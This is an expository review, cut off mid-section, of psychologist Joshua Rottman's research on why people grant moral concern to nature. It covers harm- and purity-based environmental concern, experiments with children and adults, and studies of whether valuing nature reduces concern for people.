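# Joshua Rottman's research on moral concern for nature and non-humans

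## Rottman's question and his 2014 argument about concern for nature

Joshua Rottman is a psychologist who studies why people grant moral standing to some things and not others. He is an associate professor and chairs the psychology department at Franklin & Marshall College in Pennsylvania, where his Developing Moral Values Lab studies children aged five to ten and adults. He received his doctorate from Boston University in 2015 under Deborah Kelemen, who works on how children and adults understand the natural world. Liane Young of Boston College, who works on moral judgment, co-supervised him, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, where he later spent a sabbatical.

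In 2014, while a student, Rottman argued that concern for nature has at least two separate sources: an aversion to hurting beings with minds, and a wish to keep nature pure. He has since asked whether people who value nature highly value other people less. Both projects address a broader question, worded in the notes to his interview on the podcast Philosophical Disquisitions as what leads people to give moral concern to an entity or take it away.

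### Whom people count

Something has moral standing when its treatment matters morally for its own sake. Philosophers often call this "moral status", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* ties the idea to whether anyone can wrong the entity itself. For example, kicking a neighbour's dog wrongs the dog, and perhaps the neighbour too, while denting the neighbour's car wrongs only the neighbour.

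The moral circle is the set of entities to which a person grants this standing. Psychologists usually treat membership as a matter of degree. Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025) write in *When development constricts our moral circle* that beings nearer the centre count for more, and that most people place family and friends near the centre and outgroups and animals further out.

The review *Experimental Approaches to Moral Standing* (2015) names three main factors that bring something into people's moral circle: its capacity to suffer, its intelligence or autonomy, and its disposition (benevolent creatures fare better than harmful ones). Suffering and intelligence both require a mind, so moral standing depends heavily on mind attribution, the judgment that a thing can think, feel or suffer. Humans meet all three criteria most clearly. Dogs meet them reasonably well and peat bogs poorly,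 yet some people care a great deal about peat bogs.

All of this describes what people care about morally and leaves open what they should care about. If most adults feel nothing for beetles, for example, that doesn't settle whether beetles deserve moral concern. Marshall and colleagues make the same reservation about their own work on children. Rottman has written that he wants deforestation and greenhouse gas emissions to end, but his claims are about how people come to care, and a reader who thinks forests have no moral standing could accept all of them.

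### Nature for people's sake and nature for its own sake

Researchers on environmental attitudes had long distinguished two kinds of concern for nature. Anthropocentric concern is the wish to protect nature because people need it, for example for clean water or for the sake of future generations. Biocentric concern is the wish to protect nature for its own sake. Thompson and Barton (1994), in *Ecocentric and Anthropocentric Attitudes Toward the Environment*, built scales to measure both, using "ecocentric" where Rottman would say "biocentric". Respondents to their questionnaire, *Environmental Attitudes and Motives*, rate how much they agree, for example, that the worst thing about losing the rain forest is the loss of new medicines, or that seeing natural environments destroyed makes them sad.

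In their first study, Thompson and Barton found that each scale predicted conserving behaviour independently of the other. In their second, they also linked ecocentric attitudes to an observed measure of behaviour, which is harder to fake than a questionnaire answer. Later researchers came to regard biocentric concern as the more dependable of the two, because someone who values a wetland for filtering the town's water loses that reason once the town builds a treatment plant, while someone who values the wetland itself still has theirs.

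Rottman, Kelemen and Young (2015), in *Hindering Harm and Preserving Purity*, a companion to the 2014 article, cite evidence that people who think only of human welfare tend to be more apathetic about environmental problems and to do less about them. Pizza and Kelemen (2023), in *Are humans part of the natural world*, repeat the warning that anthropocentric reasoning can sometimes work against conservation. A 2026 meta-analysis of 85 studies of tourists, listed on the journal-abstract site MetaTOC, similarly found that biospheric values (another name for biocentric ones) and personal norms were the strongest predictors of pro-environmental intentions and behaviour. These findings are correlational, so they do not show that persuading someone to value nature for its own sake would change what that person does.

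Environmental philosophers also distinguish biocentrism from ecocentrism. *Clarifying ethical stances in conservation* defines biocentrism as the view that every living being has intrinsic value, and ecocentrism as the view that species and ecosystems have it. Rottman uses "biocentric" for both, although the distinction is close to the split he goes on to propose. He suspects that concern for individual creatures and concern for whole systems are often psychologically different.

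### Two kinds of biocentric concern

In *Breaking down biocentrism*, Rottman (2014) argues that concern for nature for its own sake consists of at least two attitudes rather than one. They look alike because both lead people to defend nature without mentioning human needs.

Harm-based concern starts with mind attribution. A person who sees a mind in an animal, a tree, or nature as a whole infers that it can suffer, and then extends to it the concern she would have for any other victim. Seeing a mind is easy with a dog or an ape, but with a tree it takes anthropomorphism, the attribution of humanlike traits or mental capacities to something that is not human. Children do this readily. Rottman and colleagues note that when children explain why trees deserve protection, they often mention the suffering of a tree being cut down.

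On this account, concern for nature comes from the same psychological processes as ordinary concern for people. The only difference, Rottman writes, is that these processes are "applied to a broader moral circle". He suggests that this could explain why researchers sometimes find that anthropocentric and biocentric concern overlap.

It might also explain an odd result from research with children. Ruckert's *Children's Environmental and Moral Conceptions of Protecting an Endangered Animal* reports that in previous research only about 4 per cent of children gave biocentric reasons for protecting nature. That research had mostly used stories about damage to ecosystems and other things without feelings. If harm-based concern needs a victim with a mind, those stories were unlikely to prompt it. Ruckert used a story about an animal species instead.

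Purity-based concern does not require a victim, because the person objects to the violation of something she regards as sacred or as having a proper order or purpose. Rottman speaks of the "telos" of natural kinds, meaning the end that belongs to a thing of that kind. Someone might similarly object to the desecration of a grave while knowing that the dead feel nothing. This half of the argument grew out of Rottman's earlier interest in folk ideas of the "natural order" and their influence on how people condemn impure acts, an interest he singled out on his student page at Boston University.

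The sense of the sacred is often religious. A believer may think of the earth as God's creation and of herself as its steward. Rottman expects secular people to have purity-based concern too, through what the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca called protected values, which are things people refuse to trade away whatever they are offered. Someone with no religion may believe that no sum of money could justify the extinction of a species.

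In the companion paper, Rottman and colleagues give two more reasons why purity suits environmental damage. People excuse accidental harm far more readily than accidental impurity, which matters because hardly anyone intends to warm the climate. Slight contamination can also offend people when an equally slight harm would go unnoticed.

As the same paper makes clear, this argument assumes that people see undisturbed nature as the thing that must stay pure. Purity-based concern protects a forest only when a person sees the forest that way, so caring about purity in general does not make someone an environmentalist. Some Christians, for example, believe that God gave humans dominion over the earth so that they could exploit it as a garden, and they see developing it as a sacred duty.

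From these descriptions, Rottman predicts that harm-based concern should go mainly to sentient creatures and things that people have humanized, and should be stronger in people who tend to anthropomorphize. Purity-based concern should attach to whole natural systems, and should be stronger in people who are spiritual or who treat certain objects as having inherent value. Politics may also matter, and he cites Feinberg and Willer (2013), who found in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes* that messages about purity appealed to conservatives. He allows that one person can have both concerns at once.

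### A forest without large animals

Suppose a company plans to clear twenty hectares of old woodland for a warehouse. Only trees, ferns, fungi and insects live there. Nobody walks in the wood, and the town gets its water from somewhere else.

A person whose concern for nature is purely anthropocentric has little reason to object to the plan, apart from the carbon in the trees. A person with harm-based concern who does not anthropomorphize has little more reason to object, since she sees almost nothing there that can suffer. Someone with the same concern who does anthropomorphize may object strongly on behalf of the trees. Rottman and colleagues write that ecosystems are generally hard to defend by appealing to harm because the individual victims are hard to pick out.

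A person with purity-based concern objects whether or not anything in the wood can feel. She may also object to much smaller changes, such as a single gravel track or a row of ornamental shrubs along the edge. An offer to plant twice as many trees elsewhere may not change her mind, because she wanted to keep the original wood intact.

The two concerns can also lead people to opposite conclusions. Rottman does not discuss culling, but his account has a fairly clear implication for it. If a conservation agency proposed to shoot introduced deer that were eating the saplings in a native forest, someone moved by harm would see hundreds of individual victims, while someone moved by purity might well support the cull because it removes what does not belong. Both people could give identical answers on a questionnaire about valuing nature for its own sake, so a researcher who had only those answers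 could not predict which of them would protest.

### Separate processes or separate reasons

*Breaking down biocentrism* is a five-paragraph opinion article in *Frontiers in Psychology* and contains no new data. Rottman based the argument on other people's experiments, most of which dealt with one kind of concern at a time. In the companion paper, he and his co-authors wrote that they knew of only one published study, by Feinberg and Willer, that had directly compared how harm and purity messages affect environmental attitudes.

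The most vulnerable part of Rottman's argument is his claim that avoiding harm and preserving purity rely on "functionally distinct systems of cognitive and emotional processing". He supports this with general research about moral judgment, little of it about nature. A more modest reading is that people may reach moral judgments through a single process and defend them in the language of either harm or purity.

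Much of the older evidence doesn't show which of these readings is right, because it consists of reasons people gave when asked. In a typical study, summarized by the North American Association for Environmental Education in *Children's moral judgments and reasoning regarding environmentally harmful behaviors*, researchers asked children "Why do you think so?" and sorted the answers into anthropocentric, ecocentric and non-environmental. But stated reasons can be misleading. In a separate study of attitudes to suicide, Rottman, Kelemen and Young found that concerns about purity mainly drove people's moral judgments, even though the participants said otherwise. So a person who says that the trees are suffering may be giving a respectable reason for a reaction that had another cause.

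Work from Young's laboratory gives some support for separate processes. In *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts*, Dungan, Chakroff and Young (2017) found across three studies that people gave relatively more weight to what wrongdoers do to themselves when judging impure acts than when judging harmful ones. This suggests that the two kinds of judgment work differently. It is less clear what this implies for a forest, where the damage falls on neither the wrongdoer nor another person.

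The main challenge comes from the psychologist Kurt Gray, which is awkward for Rottman because he cites a 2012 paper by Gray, Young and Adam Waytz, *Mind perception is the essence of morality*, to support his account of harm-based concern. Gray thinks that perceived harm underlies purity judgments too. In *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues reviewed research published between 1990 and 2019 and counted about nine different understandings of purity, from respecting God to not eating disgusting things. They found no good evidence for a distinct mechanism behind them and concluded that purity is "a loose set of themes in moral rhetoric". On their view, the person who calls the woodland sacred has a victim in mind, whether God, the generations who will inherit a poorer world, or nature pictured as a mother.

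This dispute hardly matters to a campaigner, because if talk of purity wins over a voter unmoved by talk of suffering, it does so under either theory. It matters more for Rottman's predictions. If everyone who objects to the warehouse is responding to some perceived victim, they differ in whom they take the victim to be, and there is less reason to expect harm-based and purity-based concern to have different psychological profiles. A fair test would need people who sincerely see no victim in the woodland and object anyway. They are hard to find, since the obvious method is to ask people, which brings back the problem of stated reasons. The modest version of Rottman's claim, that people protect different parts of nature on different grounds, seems fairly safe, but the claim about separate systems needs evidence that a five-paragraph opinion piece could not supply.

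It is also debatable whether purity-based concern always grants nature moral standing. Someone who opposes the clearing because it insults God may think that it wrongs God rather than the forest, just as damaging a neighbour's car wrongs the neighbour. Rottman counts this concern as biocentric because the motive has nothing to do with human benefit. Under the philosophers' definition, it would be biocentric only if the forest also mattered for its own sake.

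Finally, Rottman writes "at least two", which leaves room for a third. Pizza and Kelemen suggest that seeing humans as part of nature may itself be a basic influence on environmentalism. Janhonen, Kähönen and Salmi (2026), in *Nature Relatedness as an Orientation in Moral Psychology*, still describe the psychological mechanisms of biocentrism as unclear. They propose that people come to care about nature by identifying with it, and that emotions such as awe help by weakening the boundary between self and surroundings. Someone could defend a river because she feels it is part of her, without thinking that it suffers or is holy. Rottman might reply, more convincingly for animals than for rivers, that some of this already belongs under harm, since he and his colleagues suggest that taking an animal's perspective works partly by making the animal seem more like oneself.

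## The evidence for concern based on harm and concern based on purity

The evidence for concern based on harm and concern based on purity comes from separate lines of research, and much of it is not about nature. Psychologists have shown fairly well that people become more protective of a creature when they see more of a mind in it, and that they judge impure acts somewhat differently from harmful ones. It is harder to show that either process influences people who object to clearing a forest.

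### Seeing a mind

If harm-based concern starts with attributing a mind to a creature, then information that makes the creature seem cleverer or more sensitive should make people less willing to see it hurt, even if that information has no moral content. Agrawal, Rottman and Schachner (2023) tested this with musical ability in *How musicality changes moral consideration*. In four experiments with 550 participants in total, they described animals and people, some of them as able and motivated to engage with music. Participants thought it more wrong to harm the musical ones than matched ones described neutrally or as unmusical. They also thought it less wrong to harm a person described as unmusical than one described neutrally. Participants' own musicality made no difference, so the effect was not due to musical participants favouring those like themselves.

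Participants also credited musical creatures with more emotion and intelligence, and these perceptions statistically accounted for some, but not all, of the link between musicality and wrongness (partial mediation). That fits Rottman's account, but the causal direction is uncertain. The experimenters varied musicality and only measured perceived emotion and intelligence, so participants who had already decided that a creature mattered may have credited it with a richer inner life as a result. The creatures were also all animals or people, which are easy to see as having minds.

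In *The Earth is Alive* (2025), Pizza and Kelemen assigned urban American adults to one of three videos about the history of the Earth's ecosystems. The videos presented the Earth as a thoughtful person, a living animal, or an object with no agency. People who watched the person or animal version showed more moral concern for the environment, and more biocentrism, than those who saw the object version. The animal result is more useful to conservationists, because describing the Earth as alive departs less from science than describing it as a thinker.

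In a second study, Pizza and Kelemen removed the cues to agency. They compared a scientific video about the Earth's history with awe-inspiring footage and with irrelevant information, and found no significant differences. However, viewers who still tended to attribute a mind to the Earth reasoned more morally about the environment. Pizza and Kelemen conclude that people need to see some living agency in nature before they feel much moral concern for it.

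The experiments don't quite establish this, though it would cast doubt on half of Rottman's argument if it were right. Purity-based concern is supposed to extend to things without minds. In the second study, one scientific film and one awe-inspiring film had no detectable effect, but neither was designed to make viewers see nature as something people had defiled.

Concern based on harm has its own limits, as Rottman and colleagues explain in their 2015 paper. People anthropomorphize inconsistently, and even when they do, they rank animals and plants well below humans. Anthropomorphism can also backfire. In one experiment the paper cites, people who watched a video of chimpanzees used as entertainers gave less to wildlife charities than people who watched a conservation video about wild chimpanzees. Rottman and colleagues suggest that humanizing an animal can separate it from the natural world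 in people's minds.

When people see a species as competing with them for something scarce, such as land, anthropomorphizing it reduces their concern for it. A farmer who thinks of wolves as cunning and vengeful, for example, has attributed minds to them. So attributing a mind to an animal may be necessary for harm-based concern, but it is not sufficient.

### Children and the alien planet

Rottman's earliest evidence for the purity route comes from an experiment with children. In *Aliens behaving badly*, Rottman and Kelemen (2012) showed 64 seven-year-olds drawings of aliens doing odd things on a planet called Glinhondo. Six of the twelve acts involved the aliens' bodies, such as painting their faces white, and six involved their environment, such as filling a forest with cotton balls or sprinkling blue water into a big puddle. None of the pictures showed anyone getting hurt. After each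 one, the child said whether the act was "wrong" or "OK".

Rottman and Kelemen divided the children into four groups of sixteen:

- The control group heard that the acts were boring.
- The disgust group heard that the acts were disgusting, in a room that smelled of a foul joke-shop spray.
- The unnaturalness group heard that the aliens were never meant to behave this way.
- The combined group sat in the smelly room and heard that the acts were both gross and never meant to happen.

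Children in the control group called the acts wrong 19 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent in the group that combined disgust and unnaturalness. Either one alone raised the rate to only about 50 per cent.

Regardless of what they had heard, the children also condemned more of the environmental acts (54 per cent) than the bodily ones (34 per cent). This might be because children readily see interference with nature as a violation of its proper order, or because one of the acts, blocking a river, looks like it could hurt somebody.

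A follow-up made the purity interpretation harder to sustain. The disgust group in the 2012 study had both smelled the spray and heard the word "disgusting", so the effects of the two could not be separated. Rottman, Young and Kelemen (2017), in *The Impact of Testimony on Children's Moralization of Novel Actions*, tested them separately with 120 new seven-year-olds. The smell alone had no significant effect, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. Hearing that an act was disgusting roughly tripled the odds that a child would call it wrong. Hearing that it was "angering" and irritating did the same, so the effect was not specific to disgust.

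Plain statements of principle led children to condemn even more of the acts. In a second study, 30 children heard that the aliens' acts hurt others, were unfair, hurt the aliens themselves or were weird. They condemned about seven of the twelve acts, compared with about four and a half among children who had heard emotional words. Absurd reasons, such as that painting one's face white hurts others, worked about as well as sensible ones. Some of the effect remained about three months later.

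The children's explanations also fit poorly with the purity account. Children who had heard that the acts were disgusting mentioned disgust in only about 6 per cent of their explanations. About half of all explanations in the first study appealed to harm to others, unfairness or obstruction. The mix of explanations was similar whatever the children had heard, so Rottman and colleagues suspect that the children were giving stock reasons after the fact.

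The children's reasons varied a good deal from act to act. They often said that filling the forest with cotton balls hurt others, and that blocking the river was unfair. These acts against nature were meant to be victimless, but many of the children seem to have thought they had victims. The two papers still show that seven-year-olds will quickly moralize strange treatment of an environment if an adult tells them to.

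### How much the amount matters

The better evidence that purity works differently from harm comes from adults. In three studies, Rottman and Young (2019, *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm*) tested what they call the mere-trace hypothesis, that people judging an impure act care mainly about whether any contamination happened and much less about how much.

There were two alternatives to the hypothesis. If people judge all wrongs in the same way, amount should matter equally for harm and impurity. Alternatively, since earlier research had found that people pay less attention to intent when judging impurity, they might make up for it by paying more attention to outcomes. In that case, amount should matter more for impurity.

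Rottman and Young wrote matched pairs of acts that used the same words for quantity. In one pair, a person throws a small or large rock at a farm animal, or eats a small or large amount of flesh from a corpse. Another pair compared killing two or fifty deer with drawing graffiti on two or fifty churches. The third study used much smaller quantities, such as a single drop or a teaspoon. Participants rated how wrong each act was from 0 to 100. The table shows how much their ratings rose from the smaller to the larger amount, with effect sizes in brackets, measured in standard deviations.

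| Study | Participants | Rise for harmful acts | Rise for impure acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | 14.6 points (0.44) | 4.2 points (0.14) |
| 2 | 81 | 12.0 points (0.37) | 2.9 points (0.09) |
| 3 | 168 | 9.4 points (0.27) | 4.4 points (0.12) |

Participants rated the harmful and impure acts about equally wrong overall, so ratings near the top of the scale do not alone explain why amount mattered less for the impure acts. Amount still mattered a little for impurity, and Rottman and Young accept that the difference between the two domains may be one of degree.

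The result has held up reasonably well. Adetula, Forscher and colleagues repeated the test with 783 people in Burkina Faso, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Tanzania (*The Evaluation of Harm and Purity Transgressions in Africans*). They found the same pattern, though the gap between harm and purity was only about 4.6 points.

They also reanalysed the American data, because the original statistical model had in effect assumed that a change in amount affects every participant and every scenario alike. Without that assumption, the third study's result was no longer significant, although the three studies together still showed a gap of 7.7 points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.5 to 11.9). The third study was the one that dealt with traces, so the evidence is weakest for the amounts that matter most to the argument about slight pollution.

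Rottman and colleagues made that argument in 2015, along with a similar one about accidents. Someone who drives to work, for example, adds almost nothing to global warming and doesn't intend to cause it. Both facts excuse her if people judge her by the harm she does, but much less if they think of the atmosphere as something to keep clean. The argument about accidents relies on earlier studies, and psychologists still disagree about how widely the findings of those studies apply.

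Indifference to amount also has drawbacks. Rottman and Young warn that it may make people feel it is acceptable to pollute ecosystems that are already slightly degraded. It would also be a poor guide to climate policy, which is almost entirely about amounts. Someone who cared only whether the air was tainted would see little point in halving a country's emissions.

All of this assumes that people judge environmental damage as they judge impurity, which the dosage studies do not show. Rottman and Young classed the scenarios closest to pollution, such as spraying a hazardous chemical into a residential area, as harms. People may judge an oil spill as a similar harm or as an impurity like graffiti on a church, presumably depending on how they see the coast.

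### Is impurity a kind of perceived harm?

The dosage results are also Rottman's best reply to Kurt Gray, who argues that people condemn impure acts because they perceive harm in them. If the same process produces both kinds of judgment, it is not obvious why the size of an offence should matter so much more for judgments of harm than for judgments of impurity.

One objection is that the usual examples of impurity are bizarre, and their strangeness might explain why people ignore amount when judging them. Boots (2025), in *Disentangling Weirdness from Moral Purity*, a master's project at the University of Minnesota Duluth, tested this by adding a set of weird harms. If strangeness made people ignore amount, they should have ignored it for these too. The 314 participants were sensitive to amount for both ordinary and weird harms but not for impurity, which largely answers the objection.

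Gray has a better answer, though. Gray and colleagues point out that many people have believed that impure acts do terrible harm. They give the example of Brahmins in India who believed that impure acts after a death could condemn the dead person to purgatory forever. If a single lapse can do that, a second can hardly make things much worse. A person who reasoned entirely from harm would then be insensitive to amount, as Rottman and Young found.

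In supplementary analyses, Rottman and Young report that amount also made less difference for impure acts when participants rated how harmful the acts were. Perceived harm and perceived wrongness therefore both rose less with amount for impure acts, which is roughly what Gray would predict. The evidence that impurity itself produces the effect is also mixed. In the second study, amount mattered less for acts that participants rated as more impure, but this relationship did not appear in the third.

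Both sides can also cite the work with children. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray cite the 2017 experiments as evidence that people can learn that something is wrong by hearing that it is harmful. Rottman and colleagues did find this, but they also found that children learned an act was wrong from hearing only that it was disgusting or weird. On balance, the dosage studies show that judgments of typical impure acts follow a different pattern from judgments of typical harmful ones, but they do not show that a separate mental system produces the pattern, the stronger claim Rottman made in 2014.

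### Purity as a campaign message

In 2013, research by Feinberg and Willer suggested that appeals to purity could win conservatives over to environmentalism. They found that environmental messages in newspapers and videos mostly appealed to harm. They then wrote a message that described pollution as disgusting and stressed keeping places pure. Conservatives who read it became more favourable to environmental protection and more inclined to believe in global warming than those who read a message about harm.

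Later results are mixed. Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023) review several of them in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?*. A Turkish study reproduced the effect of purity on attitudes. Wolsko and colleagues had success in 2016 with a message that combined purity with loyalty and respect for authority, but Crawford failed to replicate their main findings in an unpublished preregistered study. Hurst and Stern found that a message appealing to many values increased conservatives' support for moving away from fossil fuels but had little effect on what people intended to do.

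Kim and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 705 American adults, who read a short message about purity, loyalty or authority, or a plain one. More conservative participants had weaker intentions to conserve, and the purity message did not detectably change that. It also did not make conservatives more willing to receive further information.

Kim and colleagues' experiment differed from the 2013 study in that it compared a purity message with a plain message, had no harm message, and measured intentions instead of attitudes. Only about 30 per cent of the participants were conservative, or roughly fifty for each message. The estimate is so imprecise that the purity message could have closed up to about half of the political gap in intentions without the experiment detecting it. Still, given all the evidence, campaigners would be unwise to expect much from adding a few sentences about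 purity to a leaflet.

Survey evidence also supports Rottman and colleagues' warning that caring about purity in general does not make someone an environmentalist. In research they cite, people who cared more about purity tended to oppose measures against climate change, while people who cared more about harm tended to support them. This held even after the researchers accounted for political conservatism.

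### Spirituality

Research on spirituality has measured more directly whether people find nature itself sacred. In *Ecospirituality*, Billet, Baimel and colleagues developed an eight-item scale and gave it to 8,795 people in eight samples from the United States, Canada, Britain and Singapore. Four items concern nature's spiritual qualities, such as whether there is "sacredness in nature", and the other four concern feelings such as wonder and awe.

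People with higher scores were more likely to include nature in their moral circle. They were also more likely to say that duties and principles should govern decisions about nature, and to treat it as a sacred value, which in these studies included refusing to trade it for money. These links remained after Billet and colleagues controlled for environmental attitudes, environmentalist identity and political orientation. Rottman made a similar prediction about spiritual people in 2014.

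He also expected secular people to have such concern, and the atheists in these samples averaged 4.89 on the seven-point scale, above its midpoint. This gives his view some support, but an atheist could reach that score largely by agreeing that nature is beautiful and awe-inspiring. Scores were also largely unrelated to politics, which is slightly at odds with the idea that sacredness is a way to reach conservatives in particular. Janhonen and colleagues propose, without new data, that a sense of connection to nature could redirect the loyalty and reverence people usually keep for their own group towards nature.

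The ecospirituality findings are correlational, so they cannot show that seeing nature as sacred makes people care about it. They also do not separate purity from harm as neatly as Rottman's argument requires. Billet and colleagues note that spiritual views of nature typically give it humanlike mental qualities, although they left these qualities out of their final scale. They mention that the K'tunaxa, an Indigenous people, believe the Grizzly Bear Spirit lives in the Rocky Mountains. Someone who holds that belief might oppose building there because the place is sacred, because the spirit would be wronged, or without distinguishing between the two.

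## Whether caring about nature means caring less about people

Some people who object to clearing a wood care about refugees as much as they care about the trees, while others care more about the trees. Since 2021 Rottman has studied how common it is to put nature first, and whether people who do so care less about humans as a result. In a 2021 interview on Philosophical Disquisitions, he also discussed the broader question of whether people have a limited amount of moral concern.

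### How the Moral Expansiveness Scale works

The Moral Expansiveness Scale, which Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Moral expansiveness*, is the main tool for measuring the size of someone's moral circle. Participants sort 30 entities into four zones. An entity in the inner circle scores 3, meaning the participant feels obliged to ensure its welfare and personally responsible for its treatment. An entity in the outer circle scores 2, for moderate concern and a much weaker sense of obligation. An entity in the fringes scores 1, for minimal concern and no obligation, and one outside the moral boundary scores 0. The total therefore ranges from 0 to 90.

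The table lists the entities and their average scores from American adults in a later study, *Moral expansiveness short form* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018).

| Category | Entities | Average (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | family member, close friend, partner | 2.90 |
| Ingroup | fellow citizen, neighbour, co-worker | 2.06 |
| Revered people | charity worker, national leader, soldier | 1.90 |
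| Marginalized people | refugee, LGBT+ person, person with a mental disability | 1.79 |
| Outgroup | foreign citizen, person of another religion, supporter of the opposing party | 1.54 |
| Environment | old-growth forest, coral reef, national park | 1.36 |
| High-sentience animals | dolphin, chimpanzee, cow | 1.30 |
| Low-sentience animals | fish, chicken, bee | 1.16 |
| Plants | apple tree, rose bush, redwood | 1.05 |
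| Villains | murderer, terrorist, child molester | 0.46 |

The total is useful for predicting some things. In the 2016 research, people with higher totals were more willing, hypothetically, to give up their own lives to save others, from prisoners to coral reefs. But the total doesn't show which entities the points came from. Someone who puts all three outgroup members in the inner circle and all three environments outside the boundary gets nine points from those six entities, and so does someone who does the reverse.

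The averages also hide differences between participants. In the table, outgroups scored less than a fifth of a point higher than the environment, while individual scores in both categories typically lay about 0.8 points from the average. With such a small gap and so much variation, a large minority of participants probably ranked the environment above outgroups.

### Tree-huggers and human-lovers

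In *Tree-Huggers Versus Human-Lovers*, Rottman, Crimston and Syropoulos (2021) studied that minority. They called people "tree-huggers" if they gave more moral worth to animals and ecosystems than to humans from marginalized or stigmatized groups, and "human-lovers" if they did the opposite. Across three studies with 985 participants in total, more than a third valued nature over these groups.

The labels describe an order of preference, so this figure is not a count of misanthropes. A tree-hugger could be someone who feels strongly obliged to refugees and slightly more strongly obliged to forests, or someone who cares mildly about forests and not at all about refugees.

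The two types had the same amount of moral concern overall, as Rottman and colleagues had predicted. They reasoned that people often treat moral worth as zero-sum, so that giving more to one thing means giving less to another. They concluded that extending moral worth to animals and nature did not indicate a more expansive moral outlook in general.

They also found that, compared with human-lovers, tree-huggers tended to attribute more mental capacities to animals (anthropomorphism) and fewer to members of outgroups (dehumanization). This fits Rottman's earlier account of harm-based concern, although, as with the musical animals, the direction of causation is uncertain.

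### Do equal totals mean a fixed budget?

It is tempting to put these results together into a story about a budget. Everyone has roughly the same amount of concern to spend, tree-huggers spend more of it on nature, and stigmatized people get what is left. However, equal totals don't show this. Consider four imaginary people, with invented scores from 0 to 3 for nature and for outgroups:

| Person | Nature | Outgroups | Total |
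|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-hugger A | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Tree-hugger B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Human-lover C | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Human-lover D | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The tree-huggers and the human-lovers both have an average total of 3. But A and C care a good deal about both nature and outgroups, while B and D care little about either. The correlation between the two scores is +0.6, on a scale from −1 to +1. (Both sets of scores average 1.5. Multiplying each person's two differences from 1.5 and adding the results gives 3. Dividing that by 5, the sum of the squared differences for either score, gives 0.6.) In this population, people who care more about nature also tend to care more about outgroups.

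Now suppose four other people do have a fixed budget of three points, and score (3, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 3). The average total is again 3 for both types, but the correlation is now −1. A researcher who compared only the totals could not tell the two populations apart.

The example isn't a fluke of the numbers. Write N for a person's nature score and O for the outgroup score. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and the covariance between the total and the preference for nature is

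Cov(N + O, N − O) = Var(N) − Var(O).

The relationship between nature scores (N) and outgroup scores (O) cancels out. Whether people with higher totals tend to prefer nature therefore depends on whether nature scores vary more than outgroup scores, and is not evidence about whether one kind of concern displaces the other.

The same four people also give some reason to doubt what the finding about minds shows. The tree-huggers in the table average 1 for outgroups and the human-lovers average 2, even though concern for nature and concern for outgroups go together. This is because sorting people by which score is higher selects tree-huggers whose outgroup score is low relative to their nature score. If people attribute minds roughly in line with their concern, the sorting would also produce tree-huggers who anthropomorphize more and dehumanize more. That difference between the types would be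 real, but it would not mean that seeing minds in animals makes people see less mind in humans.

Actual scores on the scale look more like the first population than the second. Crimston and colleagues correlated 117 American adults' concern for two sorts of people (outgroups and the stigmatized) with their concern for four sorts of non-human (two of animals, plus plants and environments). All eight correlations were positive, from 0.15 to 0.48, though the weakest, between outgroups and environments, was too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. The highest and lowest total scores were also 67 points apart, so people do not all have a budget of the same size.

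In another of their studies, participants said how many members of a group would have to be facing death before they would die in the group's place. People who felt more connected to nature were somewhat more willing to die for chimpanzees, coral reefs and redwoods. Feeling connected to nature was almost unrelated to willingness to die for people from their home town, Africans, prisoners or people with intellectual disabilities (correlations between −0.04 and −0.01). The question was hypothetical and very odd, but if moral concern were limited to a fixed amount, one would expect people who felt more connected to nature to be less willing to die for other people.

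The budget idea could still be right if some people have bigger budgets than others. People with large houses tend to have expensive cars because they are rich, but each could have afforded a better car by buying a smaller house. Similarly, generous people might score high on concern for both nature and outgroups while each still faces a trade-off. Some participants may also give high ratings to everything, which would push the correlations up. To rule out a personal budget, researchers would need to raise people's concern for nature in an experiment and check whether their concern for other people fell.

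Even if each person has a limited budget of moral concern, it would force a trade-off only if they had reached its limit. The interview on Philosophical Disquisitions also discussed whether most people underuse their budget. If they do, someone could start to care about wetlands without caring less about people.

### What larger samples changed

*Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) returned to the subject with far more people. It analysed multinational surveys of 7,443 students and nationally representative samples totalling 640,178 people from the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey. Rottman is the last of its ten authors, who also include both of his co-authors from 2021.

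At least 25 per cent of participants valued nature over humans, about 35 per cent valued humans over nature, and up to 40 per cent did neither. People who put nature first held stronger pro-environmental attitudes and showed more bias against outgroups, though the latter link was weaker. But Law and colleagues found no consistent evidence that valuing nature comes at the expense of valuing humans.

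The last two results need not conflict, because a preference for nature can go with bias against outgroups even if caring about nature doesn't reduce concern for them. Among the four imaginary people, subtracting each person's outgroup score from their nature score gives a preference score that correlates at about −0.45 with concern for outgroups, even though concern for nature itself correlates with it at +0.6. A lower outgroup score raises the preference score, whatever the person thinks of nature. Some link between preferring nature and bias against outgroups is therefore close to automatic, and it is not surprising that the link was weak.

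The 2025 results are consistent with part of the earlier account. Many people do rank nature above some humans, both in the United States and elsewhere. But the results undermine the zero-sum explanation. On the newer evidence, tree-huggers share this ranking but may care about outgroups a lot or hardly at all, and there is no good reason to think that caring about trees made any of them care less about people. However, finding "no consistent evidence" of a trade-off does not show that none exists anywhere, and general social surveys probably measure moral worth more crudely than a purpose-built scale does.

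Law and colleagues found that prioritizing nature was associated with higher national levels of human development and environmental performance, but national characteristics explained only 5 to 7 per cent of the variation in how people assigned moral worth. *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later study of university students in 41 cultural groups. Nearly all the groups ranked family and friends near the top and violent criminals near the bottom. Only 21, however, ranked foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests, the same order as in the American averages above.

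### Ratings and forced choices

The Moral Expansiveness Scale doesn't limit participants' total moral concern, so they can put all 30 entities in the inner circle. Other researchers have made people divide a fixed amount of moral concern, and the choice of method has had political consequences.

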